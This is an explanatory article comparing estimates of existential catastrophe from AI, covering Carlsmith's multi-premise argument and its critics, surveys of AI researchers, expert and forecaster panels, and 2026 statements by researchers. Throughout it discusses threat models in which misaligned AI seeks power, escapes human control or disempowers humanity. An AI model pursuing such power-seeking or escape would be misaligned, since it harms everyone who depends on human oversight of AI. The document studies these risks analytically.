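Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% is much too low. Part of the dispute is about multiplying the probabilities of six steps. If people hesitate to give any step more than 90%, the result can't exceed 53%, however strong the case. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Someone who really pictured AI systems doing $1 trillion of damage might rate the next step as more likely.

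Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his result as a lower bound.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith lists the steps to catastrophe, when one could instead list the steps to safety. Suppose people must solve alignment, get every developer to use the solution, and keep it working as AI improves. If each step has an 80% chance of success, they reach safety only 51% of the time, so splitting the question this way raises the estimated risk.

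Carlsmith replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that failing to break a claim into parts can hide how many separate things it requires. A reader might give a vivid takeover story a 30% chance without noticing that it depends on factories delivering, officers obeying and inspectors seeing nothing.

As a check, Carlsmith redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But by then he knew the earlier answer and was used to thinking in six steps. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median answers. This gap may be a sign that splitting the question into premises lowers the total, but the product of the medians can also differ from the median of each forecaster's own product, because the forecaster with the median answer can change from one premise to the next.

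### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, before most of the systems discussed in earlier sections existed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues, about 15% of those invited. They asked 1,321 of these respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The question set no deadline and covered every cause, including people misusing AI.

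Other respondents were asked the narrower question of how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, higher than for the broader question. A catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so naming the cause probably made it easier to imagine. Wording mattered just as much in other questions. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of every occupation becoming automatable until 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

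Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not reliable.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Experts who knew those ideas tended to view the risk differently from those who did not, but this doesn't show whether the arguments make people worried or worried people seek out the arguments.

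### Panels since 2025

Two newer projects collected experts' views on specific kinds of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own.

The other project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran in May and June 2026. The forecasters considered both slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

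| Whose estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Only AI that seeks power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | Over 10% | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 1% | Yes |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | No |
| AI experts, Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% | No |
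| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI-caused catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% | No |
| The same experts, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | 10% | No |

Saeri and colleagues' figure is the highest partly because their threshold is much lower. A cyberattack costing $100 billion would count, although it would do only a tenth of the damage that Carlsmith's power-seeking premise requires. Their category also includes misuse and accidents, not just misaligned systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's question requires about 800 million deaths. An engineered disease could meet that threshold without any AI seeking power, while an AI that seized several governments but killed fewer people would not.

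The experts considered catastrophe five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. This comparison is more useful here than either figure alone because the same experts answered both questions under the same definition. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to governments and society having less time to adapt. An AI that speeds up its own development would shorten that time even if its goals were no worse than those of today's models.

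If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts who expected more such shifts pointed to AI tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Their concern is therefore closer to an AI-enabled coup than to an AI taking power for itself.

AI specialists and trained forecasters give similar estimates for some AI disasters, but their estimates differ much more for the worst outcomes. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, the median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the same institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of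 an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

### Individual statements in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. This figure is for human extinction, so it excludes a takeover that people survived. Hubinger called the risk from today's models low. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that the warning was about future systems that could improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. Hubinger's figure is therefore the closest of the individual figures here to the argument about self-developed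 AI, although it includes no separate probability for an AI seizing a government.

Other well-known statements concern different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His prediction doesn't include an estimate of how likely people are to build it that way.

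*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. These different definitions may explain part of the range, but they cannot explain most of it.

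Some sceptics dispute the assumptions behind these estimates. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and may automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and want governments to invest in making society more resilient. In Carlsmith's terms, this matters most for disempowerment, because slower change gives people longer to correct a failure. Hubinger's worry depends on the possibility that AI could improve itself too fast for people to make such corrections.

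AI systems give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. Their median estimate was 10%, and nearly all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers add little evidence about the danger, because models learn from much of the same text, including many of the human estimates described here.

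### The forecasters' record

People can check some forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted long-term risks and near-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress.

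That result gives no reason to prefer the specialists' high figures or the superforecasters' low ones. It does suggest raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns how soon powerful systems will exist. But the superforecasters already gave that premise 80%, more than Carlsmith did, and raising it to 100% would increase the product of their answers only from 0.21% to 0.26%.

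The most important disagreement is over whether people would stop misaligned systems after the first serious damage, and no forecaster has a track record on that question. Many informed people take the danger seriously, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. We can't tell from the estimates who is right. Averaging them would not help, because they concern different outcomes and many of the people who gave them have read the same arguments.
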